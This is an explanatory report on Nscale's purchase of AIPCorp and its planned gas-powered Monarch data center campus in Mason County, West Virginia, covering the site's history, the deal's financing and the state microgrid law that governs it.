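# Nscale's acquisition of AIPCorp and the Monarch Compute Campus

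## The buyer, the sellers and the site

On March 16, 2026, Nscale, a London company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp). AIPCorp's main asset is the Monarch Compute Campus, a planned data center and gas-fired power plant near Point Pleasant in Mason County, West Virginia. In its announcement, Nscale (2026) said it expected the campus to have 2 gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts in 2031.

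By September an Nscale manager was in charge of construction at Monarch. Crews were still doing earthmoving and groundwork but expected to start on the buildings soon, Jenkins reported in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reportedly taken 460 megawatts there for six years, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. In early December the local argument was about air pollution. Meadows (2026), in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, disputed a Sierra Club claim that Monarch could be among the country's biggest data center polluters.

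### Why power is the scarce part

AI models train and run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) describes a Texas campus where Nscale is to run roughly 104,000 Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft on about 240 megawatts. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, so the campus would use about 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, as much as an electric kettle running continuously. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the first stage of Monarch would need the output of about two reactors.

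Before a utility can connect a buyer of that size, engineers have to model whether the existing lines and substations could carry the new load on the worst day of the year. Often they couldn't, and someone then has to design the upgrades, settle who pays for them, win rights of way for new lines and order large transformers, which have long waiting lists. Other applicants may be ahead in the queue, and if one drops out, the engineers may have to redo the study. The process can take years. The delay hurts an AI company more than it would a steel mill, because AI chips go out of date quickly and earn nothing while they sit in a warehouse.

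Data Center Frontier argues that the industry's bottleneck used to be getting GPUs, and is now getting power, land, permits, chips, money and customers in place at the same time.

Monarch's developers want to avoid the queue for a grid connection by using behind-the-meter power, which is electricity that a customer makes and uses on its own site without sending it through the public grid. The engines, batteries and computers would together form a microgrid, a local network of generators and users that can run apart from the public grid. A 2025 state law, House Bill 2014, sets the rules for this in West Virginia. The developers still have to wait for engines, gas pipelines and air permits, but they are betting that this will take less time than waiting for the utility. They would also lose the grid as a backup when something breaks.

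### Nscale

Nscale came out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne, in 2024. A crypto miner finds cheap electricity, builds sheds full of chips beside it and keeps them running. An AI cloud company does much the same with more expensive chips and more demanding customers. Nscale's founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, started out in an Australian coal mine, according to EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia*.

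The industry calls such a company a neocloud, a newer cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nscale calls itself a hyperscaler, a term for companies that run data centers at the largest scale, such as Microsoft or Google. Its investors may well come to agree, but its numbers for 2026 are those of a small company with very large plans.

The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* put the number of chips running in August 2026 at about 25,000, out of nearly 289,000 active or under contract. More than nine in ten of the chips in Nscale's pitch to investors were therefore not yet running. The article also gives the company's data center capacity "today" as 831 megawatts, but 25,000 chips would draw only a little under 60 megawatts at the Texas rate. Most of the 831 megawatts must therefore be capacity without running GPUs, whether Nscale has built it, leased it or only secured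 it. By this rough estimate, the first stage of Monarch alone would have about 35 times the power that all of Nscale's running chips were using.

The Next Web reported that Nscale's revenue was about $33 million for all of 2025, then about $37 million in one quarter of 2026 and more than $100 million in the next. The $51 billion in the article's headline is total contract value, which is what customers would pay over the full life of signed contracts. A contract counts in full on the day it is signed, even if the first chip switches on years later. On September 18 Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Holloway (2026), in *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*, reported revenue of $140.6 million and a loss of $1.02 billion from that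 filing. The revenue figure is consistent with the sum of the two 2026 quarters. According to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York*, Nscale planned to list in New York under the symbol NSCL, and press reports said it was seeking a valuation of $35 billion.

Nscale's valuation had been rising quickly well before that. In September 2025 the company raised $1.1 billion in a round led by Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, with Nvidia, Nokia and the investment firm Point72 also taking part. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake, as Bloomberg reported in *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). If that payment bought the whole stake, it implies a value of about $3.1 billion for the company. In early March 2026, possibly less than two weeks before the AIPCorp deal, Nscale raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation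 of $14.6 billion, nearly five times the value implied in September, less than six months earlier. EnergyTech attributes the $2 billion to Nvidia alone, but this appears to be a mistake, since Data Center Frontier gives it as the size of the whole round.

Part of Nscale's appeal to its new investors was its list of sites. Data Center Frontier counts projects in Texas, Norway, Portugal, Britain and Finland, most of them tied to a grid connection, a landlord or a local partner. Nscale leases the Texas campus from another company, Ionic Digital, and the Norwegian project is a joint effort with Aker and OpenAI that runs on renewable power. Another part of the appeal was the board, which includes Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, and Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister. The Week, in *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026), called the company's potential "untested", and the *Financial Times*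 had already asked whether Nscale had enough physical infrastructure to support its valuation. Monarch addresses a different concern, that Nscale depended on others for its electricity. It does not yet address the concern that Nscale had built so little, because Monarch was still unbuilt in March.

### Fidelis, 8090 Industries and the hydrogen plan

The sellers were Fidelis New Energy, an energy developer in Houston, and 8090 Industries, an investment firm. Daniel Shapiro co-founded and led Fidelis. He and Bengt Jarlsjo, a co-founder of AIPCorp, have worked together for more than 20 years, according to AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026). EnergyTech lists 8090 Industries as an investor in Nscale too. If so, 8090 had an interest on both sides of the sale, so its approval of the price is weaker evidence that the price was good.

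AIPCorp dates Fidelis's work on Monarch to 2021, a date to treat with some caution because Fidelis was promoting something else in Mason County for most of the time since then. The documentary record begins on December 15, 2022, when the state gave land north of Point Pleasant a special status for industrial development. The fullest account of the early plan is the West Virginia Department of Economic Development's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), a contract between the state and the Fidelis subsidiary Mountaineer GigaSystem LLC that took effect on July 6, 2023.

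Mountaineer GigaSystem was to make hydrogen, a clean-burning fuel, from natural gas, a process that also produces carbon dioxide. Fidelis would capture the carbon dioxide, pipe it to storage sites and pump it into the pore space of deep rock, the tiny gaps between the grains, largely under state forests and wildlife areas. The first phase was to produce 640 metric tons of hydrogen a day and include a 75-megawatt biomass power plant. The contract mentions data center operators only as one kind of business that might want the hydrogen.

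Fidelis did not own the land at that point. Its subsidiaries held options to buy four adjoining properties totaling more than 1,000 acres. An appendix to the contract itemizes the roughly $29.7 million Fidelis had spent so far. More than half, $16.4 million, was a share of the company's payroll, and $9.4 million had gone into carbon capture and storage. The land options had cost $252,834.

Governor Jim Justice announced the plan on August 16, 2023. His office's announcement, *Gov. Justice announces Fidelis New Energy to build hydrogen project* (2023), gave the data centers their own name, the Monarch Cloud Campus. It described four phases at about $2 billion each, with the first hydrogen in 2028. The data centers were to run on hydrogen with no net carbon emissions and could reach 1,000 megawatts for a further $5 billion or more.

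The promised benefits varied between documents. The contract listed 125 permanent jobs and over 5,500 construction jobs, while the governor cited 800 permanent and 4,200 construction jobs. The permanent job figures differ mostly because the 125 are for the first phase and the 800 are for all four. The public revenue figures are harder to reconcile. The governor's office expected carbon storage alone to bring the state over $100 million a year once all four phases were running, but the contract gave $105 million as the total from taxes, land leases and storage royalties. Newspapers then reported the $105 million alongside the $2 billion investment, although the revenue was a forecast for the expanded project and the investment was for phase one.

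### The state's loan

To win the project, West Virginia offered up to $62.5 million in loans that it would forgive if Fidelis met certain targets. The state Economic Development Authority approved the loans on the morning of the governor's announcement. The state treasurer's representative cast the only vote against them, as The Intermountain reported in *Officials approve delayed Mason County project* (2023).

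The first $25 million was for preparation. Within two years of getting the money, Fidelis had to drill a test well to sample the rock and apply for its main air permits and a Class VI permit, which is needed to inject carbon dioxide for permanent storage. It had to have the permits within three years. The contract required only applications by the two-year deadline, although press accounts said the air permits had to be "in hand" by then. Fidelis would get the other $37.5 million once it had met these requirements, and the state would forgive that sum if, six years on, the company had invested $2 billion and employed 125 people at an average of $110,000 a year. If it fell short on jobs, it would repay in proportion to the shortfall.

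The terms were generous to Fidelis, which put up no collateral. The $31 million budget for the preparatory work included $10.8 million for Fidelis's staff time and overhead, compared with $7 million for the test well and $6 million for seismic surveys. If the rock proved unsuitable, or if commercial or technical problems beyond anyone's control made the project infeasible, the state would forgive whatever Fidelis had spent of the first $25 million. In return, Fidelis would hand back the unspent money and give the state its permits, well data and engineering work. That protects the public a little, since the state would learn what lies under its forests.

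Opponents at the authority's meeting did not think it protected the public enough. The Sierra Club's organizer called the technology unproven and the loan a gamble with taxpayers' money. Morgan King, then of the West Virginia Rivers Coalition, argued that nobody was making hydrogen from shale gas at scale and that it cost too much to be a sound business. Pete Hollis, who led carbon storage at Fidelis, replied that the company used only commercially proven methods and that storage would not touch drinking water. One Charleston resident, quoted in The Dominion Post's *State officials announce hydrogen plant with big public investment*, asked whether the carbon dioxide would reach the forests by truck or by pipeline. The contract already provided for pipelines, but it also had a confidentiality clause and barred the state from making public statements about it without Fidelis's consent, so it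 is not surprising that people at the meeting lacked basic facts.

It is unclear whether the state paid out the loan it had promised. The contract called for the first $25 million within 30 days of July 6, 2023, which was before the authority had voted. *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands* (Adams, March 2026) gave the loan's terms and deadlines but no figure for money paid or forgiven. If the state did pay in the late summer of 2023, the permit deadlines ran out in the late summer of 2026, unless the parties had extended them. A company that drops hydrogen because AI looks like a better business would seem to have a weak claim to the contract's exception for problems beyond its control. But the contract also allows amendments, and the state agreed not to refuse reasonable ones without good cause.

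### From hydrogen to gas engines

For a while Fidelis acted as if it meant to store carbon. In September 2023 it announced that it had hired Battelle, a research organization with a carbon storage business, to drill the test well, survey the rock and apply for several injection permits (Fidelis New Energy, 2023). The well and the seismic survey would have been the right first steps both for the project as described and for collecting on the loan.

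The fuel changed first. On February 25, 2025, Governor Patrick Morrisey, Justice's successor, announced that Fidelis would work with Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of power plant equipment, on a facility at the Mountaineer site, as Simms reported in *Governor Patrick Morrisey announces major economic development project in Mason County* (2025). The facility would use Babcock & Wilcox's BrightLoop process to turn coal, biomass or natural gas into energy that the partners called carbon-neutral over its life cycle. Fidelis New Energy (2025) said in its own release that it intended the technology, once scaled up to larger units, to power an AI data center campus on the site. In 2023 data centers had been only one of several intended buyers, alongside greenhouses, transport and steel.

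Eleven months later the low-carbon part was gone too. Fidelis and 8090 Industries launched AIPCorp on the morning of January 28, 2026, and that afternoon AIPCorp, the equipment maker Caterpillar and its dealer Boyd CAT announced an order for 2 gigawatts of natural gas generators, according to the West Virginia Daily News. CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject* describes AIPCorp as a joint venture of its two founders. They created it to own and run Monarch and, if that worked, to copy it elsewhere.

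The joint release (Caterpillar, 2026) covers gas engines, batteries and selective catalytic reduction equipment, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust but not carbon dioxide. It includes no hydrogen plant or carbon storage, and gives no reason for the change. King's earlier doubt about the cost of hydrogen fits what happened better than Fidelis's confidence in 2023. But the simplest explanation may be that customers for AI power had appeared and wanted it soon, and gas engines could be ordered as a standard product.

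Jim Justice, by then a US senator, presented the launch as the result of the 2023 deal in a statement from his office. That is fair about the people and the place, but not about the product. The state had sought a hydrogen plant that would pay it to store carbon dioxide underground, and without that storage the state receives no storage royalties.

The plans for the site had also grown, from 1,000 megawatts of data centers in the 2023 announcement to 8 gigawatts of planned generation, and the land had more than doubled. Nscale gives the area as "up to" 2,250 acres, while Adams and Marcellus Drilling News's *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026) give it as 2,380. The campus includes the former Clements State Nursery, which the state's Division of Natural Resources stopped operating in 2021, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026).

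Data Center Frontier argues, reasonably, that the engine order set Monarch apart from its rivals. Many AI campuses of that period had only land, an artist's rendering and the hope of a grid connection, whereas AIPCorp had ordered a specific engine model, with deliveries scheduled from September 2026 to August 2027. In January, AIPCorp and Caterpillar planned to bring 2 gigawatts online in 2027, but by the time of the sale in March the target had slipped to the first half of 2028.

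AIPCorp had been public for 47 days when it signed a definitive agreement to be acquired by Nscale. A definitive agreement is a binding purchase contract, though some conditions may still have to be met before the purchase closes. The companies named no price that day. Nscale (2026) also announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1.35 gigawatts of computing at Monarch. A letter of intent states that two parties intend to make a contract, but usually does not bind them on the main terms. The computing would run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, which are rack-sized computers with 72 GPUs each.

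State politicians praised the sale. The next evening, opponents met at a clubhouse in Point Pleasant, and King, now with West Virginia Citizen Action, told them the concerns were the same whoever owned the project, beginning with a lack of openness from the companies and the government. The county has since attracted a second big project, a $12 billion data center by Starwood Digital Ventures that the state announced in September, as Schulz reported in *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County* (2026).

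### Main dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fidelis starts developing the site | AIPCorp |
| December 15, 2022 | State gives the site special industrial status | West Virginia Department of Economic Development |
| July 6, 2023 | Loan contract between the state and Mountaineer GigaSystem takes effect | West Virginia Department of Economic Development |
| August 16, 2023 | State authority approves the loans; governor announces the hydrogen plant and Monarch Cloud Campus | The Intermountain |
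| September 5, 2023 | Fidelis announces the hiring of Battelle | Fidelis New Energy |
| February 25, 2025 | Governor announces the BrightLoop plan | Simms |
| 2025 | West Virginia passes House Bill 2014 | Data Center Frontier |
| January 28, 2026 | Fidelis and 8090 Industries launch AIPCorp; AIPCorp announces its generator order | West Virginia Daily News |
| March 16, 2026 | Nscale agrees to buy AIPCorp and announces the Microsoft letter of intent | EnergyTech |
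| April 20, 2026 | Monarch's new owners apply for a construction permit | Marcellus Drilling News |
| August 2026 | Press reports the Anthropic contract | Kobie |
| September 3, 2026 | State announces a second data center project in Mason County | Schulz |
| September 18, 2026 | Nscale announces its S-1 filing | Nscale |
| September 20, 2026 | Site manager reports that building work is about to start | Jenkins |
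| December 2026 | Dispute over the Sierra Club's pollution claim | Meadows |

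## What Nscale agreed to buy and how it is paying

On March 12, 2026, The Information reported that Nscale had agreed to buy AIPCorp. Nscale confirmed the deal on March 16, the same day that AIPCorp and Nscale's Norwegian shareholder Aker published their own announcements. The three announcements describe AIPCorp's assets differently, and only Aker disclosed anything about how Nscale would pay.

Where the announcements from Nscale, AIPCorp and Aker conflict, Aker's version of the facts is probably the safest. Nscale and AIPCorp were private companies issuing press releases, while Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) was a stock-exchange notice governed by Norwegian securities law and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, under which a listed company can be penalized for misleading investors. Aker was also well placed to know the facts. Its chief executive,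 Øyvind Eriksen, was vice chair of Nscale's board, and Aker was about to become Nscale's largest shareholder, according to a notice that Aker (2026) published on March 9. Aker's prediction that the purchase would create "material value" for shareholders deserves less weight, since Aker was one of them.

| | Nscale | AIPCorp | Aker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The deal "secures" a site of up to 2,250 acres | A 2,250-acre project | AIPCorp "holds rights to acquire" 2,250 acres |
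| Eventual power | Over 8 gigawatts possible, about 8 planned for 2031 | Over 8 gigawatts | Potential for up to 8 gigawatts |
| Fuel | Not mentioned | Marcellus Shale gas, through several pipelines | Natural gas |
| Staff | Everyone at AIPCorp and Fidelis joins Nscale | 22 people named | Not mentioned |
| Form of payment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cash and shares |
| Price | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

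As of March 16, Nscale had signed a contract to buy AIPCorp but did not yet own it, though the headline of its release used the word "acquiring." Nscale becomes the owner at closing, once the parties have met any remaining conditions and it has paid.

### The land

The most important difference is over the land. According to Aker, AIPCorp owned only rights to buy the site, not the site itself, when it agreed to be acquired. These rights were most likely options like those Fidelis held in 2023, although signed purchase contracts that had not yet closed would also fit Aker's phrase.

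An option gives its holder the right to buy a property on agreed terms until a deadline. The holder pays the landowner a fee, usually small compared with the price of the land, and loses only that fee if it decides not to buy. The landowner keeps the title until the holder exercises the option and pays for the property. Until then, the holder normally can't build on the land, and can't use it as security for a construction loan.

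Options are a cheap way to assemble a large site. The options Fidelis held in 2023 had cost it at most about $253 an acre. An option that fixes the price also stops the landowner from raising it after learning that an AI company wants the land.

Nscale's word "secures" is defensible because the owner can't sell the property to anyone else while an option lasts, so whoever controls AIPCorp controls who gets the site. "Up to" 2,250 acres also makes more sense for options than for land already owned, because a buyer can exercise some options and let the others lapse. But a reader of Nscale's release could easily conclude that it was buying 2,250 acres, when it was buying a company with options on them.

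There appears to be no published count of the acres bought since. Nscale must have the right to use some of the site, because crews were already moving earth there when Jenkins reported from it in September. Nscale had most likely bought the parcels where they were working, though a lease or an early-entry agreement with the owner would also have allowed the work. Marcellus Drilling News used a larger figure of 2,380 acres in May, but that figure had already appeared in the press in March, so it is not evidence of purchases after the deal.

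The state may still control part of the site. In October the governor's office announced that a grove of American chestnut trees at the former state nursery would be moved in late 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a 404 Media report. Nscale said it had never planned to cut the trees down. Because the state was setting the schedule, it seems to have kept some control over the nursery, by ownership or by agreement. The deeds recorded with the Mason County clerk would show how much of the site Nscale owns, and West Virginia deeds usually come with a declaration of the price.

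### What else came with the company

Nscale could in principle have bought only the land rights. Buying the whole company usually leaves permits, contracts and official designations in that company's name, so the new owner does not have to apply for or negotiate them again. Some contracts, however, let the other party object to a change of owner.

The designation matters a great deal for Monarch because a competitor could buy farmland elsewhere in the county within months but would then have to get the same status from the state. AIPCorp described the campus as a state-certified microgrid that keeps older rights under existing law and has wider ones under House Bill 2014.

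The acquisition also included AIPCorp's January order for 2 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators. An order of that size is valuable when engines are scarce, but Nscale would have to pay whatever AIPCorp still owed on it. That amount is hard to tell because none of the three announcements gives the price of the engines or the deposit AIPCorp had put down.

It is less clear what rights AIPCorp had to the pipelines. AIPCorp wrote that Monarch "is powered by" gas from the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation under much of the region. It said the gas comes through several pipelines, including the Prosperity Line, which runs for 30 miles within West Virginia. But the campus did not yet have a power plant to burn the gas. AIPCorp credited Fidelis with developing the gas infrastructure, but did not explain whether AIPCorp owned the Prosperity Line, had a contract to use it or was still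 arranging its construction. CommercialSearch named the supplier as "Marcellus Shale Gas Co.", apparently mistaking the rock formation for a company.

CommercialSearch also described Monarch as part of a larger hydrogen project, but neither Nscale nor AIPCorp mentioned hydrogen in March.

The buyer of a company normally takes on its debts and obligations. One possible obligation here is the state's 2023 loan contract with Mountaineer GigaSystem, the Fidelis subsidiary. Nscale agreed to buy AIPCorp and take on the Fidelis staff, but that does not necessarily mean it bought Fidelis and all its subsidiaries. It is unclear whether Nscale acquired Mountaineer GigaSystem or the sellers kept it, so it is also unclear who would have to repay any money the state had lent under the contract.

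Nscale's lawyers would have had to look into such questions. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Nscale on Acquisition of American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) lists specialists in real estate, construction, tax, employee benefits and the rules of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas. Nscale evidently wanted some federal energy advice even though the power plant is designed to stay off the public grid.

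### The energy division in Houston

Nscale put the people it was hiring into a new division in Houston, where AIPCorp was based. Nscale called it Nscale Energy & Power, while AIPCorp called it Nscale Global Energy & Power. Daniel Shapiro, who had been AIPCorp's chief executive, was to lead it, with Bengt Jarlsjo as deputy. Their job was to develop Monarch first and then support Nscale's projects elsewhere.

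Building a 2-gigawatt power plant takes people who can negotiate gas supply, get air permits and manage an engine contract, and a company that rents out chips would have few such people. The division's senior posts cover commercial deals, development, engineering, delivery, finance and the management of finished plants.

The deal kept much of the old team together. For example, the head of development is Pete Hollis, who ran carbon storage at Fidelis and was to put carbon dioxide under the state's forests. He is now developing a gas plant without carbon capture on the same site.

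The team is small for the task. AIPCorp named 22 people: Shapiro, Jarlsjo, seven senior managers and 13 others, including four associates, an analyst and an office manager. Six of the 13 have the surname Shapiro or Jarlsjo, so AIPCorp was probably in part a family firm. The list may not be complete. Nscale said all the staff of AIPCorp and Fidelis would join, but CommercialSearch wrote that only part of the team would. But the engineering contractors will do most of the design and construction, and a developer's own staff mainly has to choose and supervise them.

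Nscale also credited the AIPCorp team with "nearly a decade of experience" in AI infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with the company's history, since even Fidelis dated its work at the site only to 2021 and had spent most of the time since then promoting hydrogen. Some of the staff may have worked on data centers before, but their experience together was mainly in energy projects.

### Cash, shares and Aker's stake

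Paying partly in shares lets Nscale keep cash for construction. It also gives the sellers a stake in Monarch's success, since their shares will lose value if the project fails and Nscale's share price falls as a result. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but Nscale had confidentially sent US regulators a first draft of its registration statement on February 17, a month before the deal, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). If Nscale told the sellers about the draft, they had a good reason to accept shares, because they could expect them to have a market price fairly soon.

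New shares leave existing owners with a smaller part of a company that should be worth more. Aker expected its stake to fall from 23.9% to 22.7% on a fully diluted basis, which counts the shares that would exist if everyone with options or similar rights used them.

This figure seems almost useless for estimating the price, because Aker said on March 16 that the fall in its stake followed three events together: the AIPCorp purchase, the $2 billion Series C funding round, and the "roll-up" of a joint venture, in which Aker swapped its half of a Norwegian business for Nscale shares. Aker also put $350 million of cash into the round, which raised its stake while other investors diluted it.

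The fall in Aker's stake from 23.9% to 22.7% must come mainly from the shares that Nscale issued for AIPCorp, because the 23.9% already includes the funding round and the roll-up. On March 9 Aker announced that the round and the roll-up would together raise its stake from 9.3% to 23.9%. The cash accounts for only a small part of that rise, since $350 million buys about 2.4% of a company valued at $14.6 billion. Most of the rest came from the roll-up and from an earn-out, an additional payment that depends on agreed conditions. On March 27 Aker (2026) confirmed that it had completed all of these steps, and again gave 22.7% as its expected stake after the AIPCorp purchase closed.

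The size of the share payment can be calculated from the fall in Aker's stake. If Nscale had 1,000 fully diluted shares before the purchase, Aker held 239 of them. For those 239 to become 22.7% of the total, Nscale would have to issue about 53 new shares, or 5.3% of the old total. At the Series C valuation, they would be worth about $770 million. Aker's *First Quarter Results 2026* (2026) gives a slightly higher stake than expected at the end of March, 22.76%, which implies about 50 new shares worth about $730 million.

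A reasonable estimate for the share part is therefore about $750 million. The total price of AIPCorp is unknown, because the cash part could be anything from a token sum to more than the share part. The two sides may also have valued Nscale's shares above or below the Series C price when they agreed how many to exchange. If Nscale granted share options to new staff or directors in the same weeks, the estimate wrongly includes those too.

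Aker's accounts suggest a further reason to treat the dollar figure as approximate. Aker valued its stake at 32.1 billion kroner at the end of March. It recorded its $350 million cash investment as 3.4 billion kroner, which implies a rate of about 9.7 kroner to the dollar and puts the stake at $3.3 billion. If that is 22.76% of Nscale, the whole company was worth about $14.5 billion. Aker thus seems to have kept Nscale's Series C valuation and applied it to a smaller stake, adding nothing for Monarch. That is ordinary caution without a new funding round to set a price, but it is odd given the "material value creation" Aker had announced two weeks before the quarter ended.

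Even $750 million would be a very good result for the sellers. It is about 25 times the $29.7 million that Fidelis reported spending on the project by mid-2023, though the sellers had spent more by 2026, including whatever they had paid toward the engines. For Nscale, it is a small part of what the campus will cost. It comes to about $375,000 per megawatt over the first 2 gigawatts, whereas EnergyTech cites construction costs of $10 million per megawatt for data centers and $20 million for those built for AI. Paying an extra 2% to 4% could be a bargain if owning Monarch saves Nscale a year or two of waiting for electricity. If the plant is late, Nscale will have paid several hundred million dollars for land options, a state designation and a place in Caterpillar's order book.

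### Closing, and what the S-1 may settle

The purchase probably closed between March 27 and March 31, but no exact date has emerged. Late on March 27, Aker still described the purchase as a future event. In a May 8 presentation, Aker gave its stake as of March 31 "after" the acquisition and said the purchase "was settled" in cash and shares.

Closing within 15 days of signing would be quick, because companies making a large purchase in the United States normally have to notify the antitrust authorities and then wait 30 days. Nscale could still have done it, since companies can file the notice before signing the final contract, and some purchases are exempt, including those of some undeveloped land. Alternatively, Aker may have calculated its March 31 stake as if the deal had already closed. Even then, Aker's use of the past tense means that the purchase was almost certainly complete by May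 8.

The press coverage reviewed for this report does not establish the total price, the split between cash and shares, any payments tied to milestones or the accounting treatment. The S-1 that Nscale filed in September may well state them, because it includes accounts for the six months to June 30, a period that covers the closing, and the notes to such accounts normally describe any important purchase.

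Milestone payments would make sense in a deal like this one, because much of Monarch's value depended on events that had not happened by March, such as the air permits and the first power. A cautious buyer would want to pay for those only when they came, and Nscale had already agreed to an earn-out with Aker. But Aker's figures weakly suggest that Nscale was not holding back many shares for later. Aker expected its stake in the issued shares to fall from 27.3% to 25.8%, which implies about 21 new shares for every 100 Aker owned. The fully diluted figures imply about 22. If Aker counted shares promised for later in its fully diluted total, a large block of them should have made the second number clearly bigger. However, companies often leave such shares out, and milestone payments in cash would not affect either number.

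How Nscale accounts for the purchase depends on whether AIPCorp counted as a business or a collection of assets. If nearly all of AIPCorp's value lay in one asset or a group of similar ones, Nscale could record the purchase as assets at cost. If AIPCorp counted as a business, Nscale would have to value each part separately and record anything it paid above the total as goodwill. It would have to write down that goodwill if Monarch performed worse than expected. Under either treatment, any payment that Shapiro or Jarlsjo would lose by leaving the company would normally count as wages. If a purchase price is published, it might therefore leave out some of what the founders stand to receive.

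Rijo reports that in early May Nscale reorganized under a new parent company, Nscale Limited, and split each share into 60. The split didn't change the sellers' percentage stake. At the $35 billion valuation mentioned in press reports about the listing, the shares issued for AIPCorp would be worth about $1.7 billion, or somewhat less after any dilution since March. The sellers probably can't sell them soon, because Nscale expects almost all its shareholders to agree not to sell for 180 days after the offering.

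## The West Virginia law that lets the campus make its own power

When Nscale bought AIPCorp, it also acquired the Monarch site's legal status as a microgrid district certified by West Virginia. Normally, a company that builds a power plant and sells the electricity to other businesses becomes a utility, and a state commission decides whether it may build the plant and what it may charge. The certification exempts Monarch's owner from most of that regulation.

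The current rules come from House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act. Governor Patrick Morrisey made the bill a priority and signed it at the end of April 2025, according to The Intelligencer (2025). The law provides separate certifications for the power supply and the data center, and a campus like Monarch can use both.

### Microgrid districts and high-impact data centers

The *Certified Microgrid Development Program*, a section of the West Virginia state code, sets the conditions for microgrid districts, where businesses can buy electricity from generators inside the district. A district can cover at most 2,250 acres, nearly all in one piece. The state's Secretary of Commerce may certify a district after finding that it would have a significant and positive economic impact and is necessary to attract at least two businesses. No more than 10% of the electricity may leave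 the district, and only for sale on the wholesale market, where utilities and traders buy in bulk.

A high-impact data center goes into service on or after July 1, 2025 and has a "critical IT load" of at least 90 megawatts. *West Virginia Code Chapter 11 Article 6N* defines that load as the power capacity reserved for computers and their supporting equipment. The 460 megawatts that Anthropic has reportedly taken at Monarch would probably be several times the threshold.

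Developers must tell the state what kinds of generators they plan to use, but the law does not rule out any fuel. The West Virginia Legislature's *Data Centers*, the section that gives the reasons for the law, lists coal mine methane blended with natural gas among the state's attractions.

The earlier law, Senate Bill 4001 of 2022, allowed only two districts and was meant for electricity from renewable sources, so a campus running on gas engines would not have fit it. CommercialSearch describes the 2025 law, House Bill 2014, as expanding the Monarch site's designation to include additional power generation. The new law kept the two-district limit but exempted any district where high-impact data centers use more than 70% of the electricity, so in practice the state can now certify any number of self-powered AI campuses.

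### From application to certification

A developer that wants a new microgrid district goes through four steps:

1. At least 120 days before applying, it tries in good faith to negotiate a power supply from the local utility. It can skip this step if it plans to generate 300 megawatts or more, or if it will have no link to the utility once construction is over.
2. It sends the Secretary of Commerce a confidential letter of intent, which covers the location, acreage, investment, evidence of financial capacity, milestones, generators, expected demand, backup power and wholesale sales.
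3. The Secretary checks the project against the conditions for a district.
4. The Secretary certifies the district or declines to. A certification is final.

The law sets no deadline for the decision and requires no public hearing. The West Virginia Department of Commerce's application instructions, *Certified Microgrid Development Program (CMDP)*, list the 70% share for data centers as a condition for every applicant, which suggests that both of the ordinary places are taken.

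Certification of a high-impact data center is simpler. The developer checks its plans against the definition and notifies the state within 30 days of finding that they meet it. The Secretary then has 14 days to confirm the certification. For example, Google applied on a Tuesday for its planned data center in neighboring Putnam County, and Morrisey announced the project within 72 hours, according to Tony (2026), in *Details scarce, advocate concerns many on Google's Putnam County data center plans*.

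The law gives the Secretary much less freedom in certifying data centers than in certifying microgrid districts. The Secretary "may" certify a microgrid district but "shall" certify a data center that meets the definition, which is mostly about size.

### What "grandfathered" means

AIPCorp calls Monarch "grandfathered" because House Bill 2014 exempts older districts from several of its new requirements. The state gave the Monarch site its district status in December 2022, before the cutoff of January 1, 2024. Under the law, the 2025 amendments also cannot be interpreted as revoking an existing certification.

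Monarch's owner therefore did not have to send a new letter of intent or show that it had first tried to buy power from the utility. A 2-gigawatt project would have been exempt from the second requirement anyway because of its size. Monarch is also exempt from the rule that only new electricity demand qualifies and from a ban on special tax deals for power plants in microgrid districts. The 10% limit on sales outside the district still applies, as does a rule against charging utility customers for the district's costs.

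So Monarch is exempt from much of the new law's paperwork and is also free to burn gas under that law. But the exemption may save it little time compared with a new competitor, since the state acted quickly for Google.

The law probably also explains the figure of "up to 2,250 acres" in Nscale's announcement, since that is the largest size the state allows for a district. If the larger figure of 2,380 acres is right, about 130 acres must lie outside the district, and Monarch's generators could not supply computers there directly.

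### What the utility commission and the county lose

The Public Service Commission, which regulates West Virginia's utilities, can't regulate a generator's rates or conditions of service inside a microgrid district, or hear complaints about them. The generator doesn't need a certificate of convenience and necessity, which is the commission's finding that the public needs a project. If it qualifies as a wholesale generator under federal law, it doesn't need a siting certificate either.

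The loss of rate regulation hardly matters to Microsoft or Anthropic, which can negotiate their own contracts. The loss of a siting case matters more to the neighbors, because it is one of the places where they can question a developer under oath about noise, location and need.

The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* bars counties and cities from limiting a certified project "in any way". They can't apply rules on zoning, land use, noise, lighting or views. They also can't require building permits or local licenses, or inspect the buildings. The developer must still follow the State Building Code, but this section of the law doesn't assign anyone else to check compliance.

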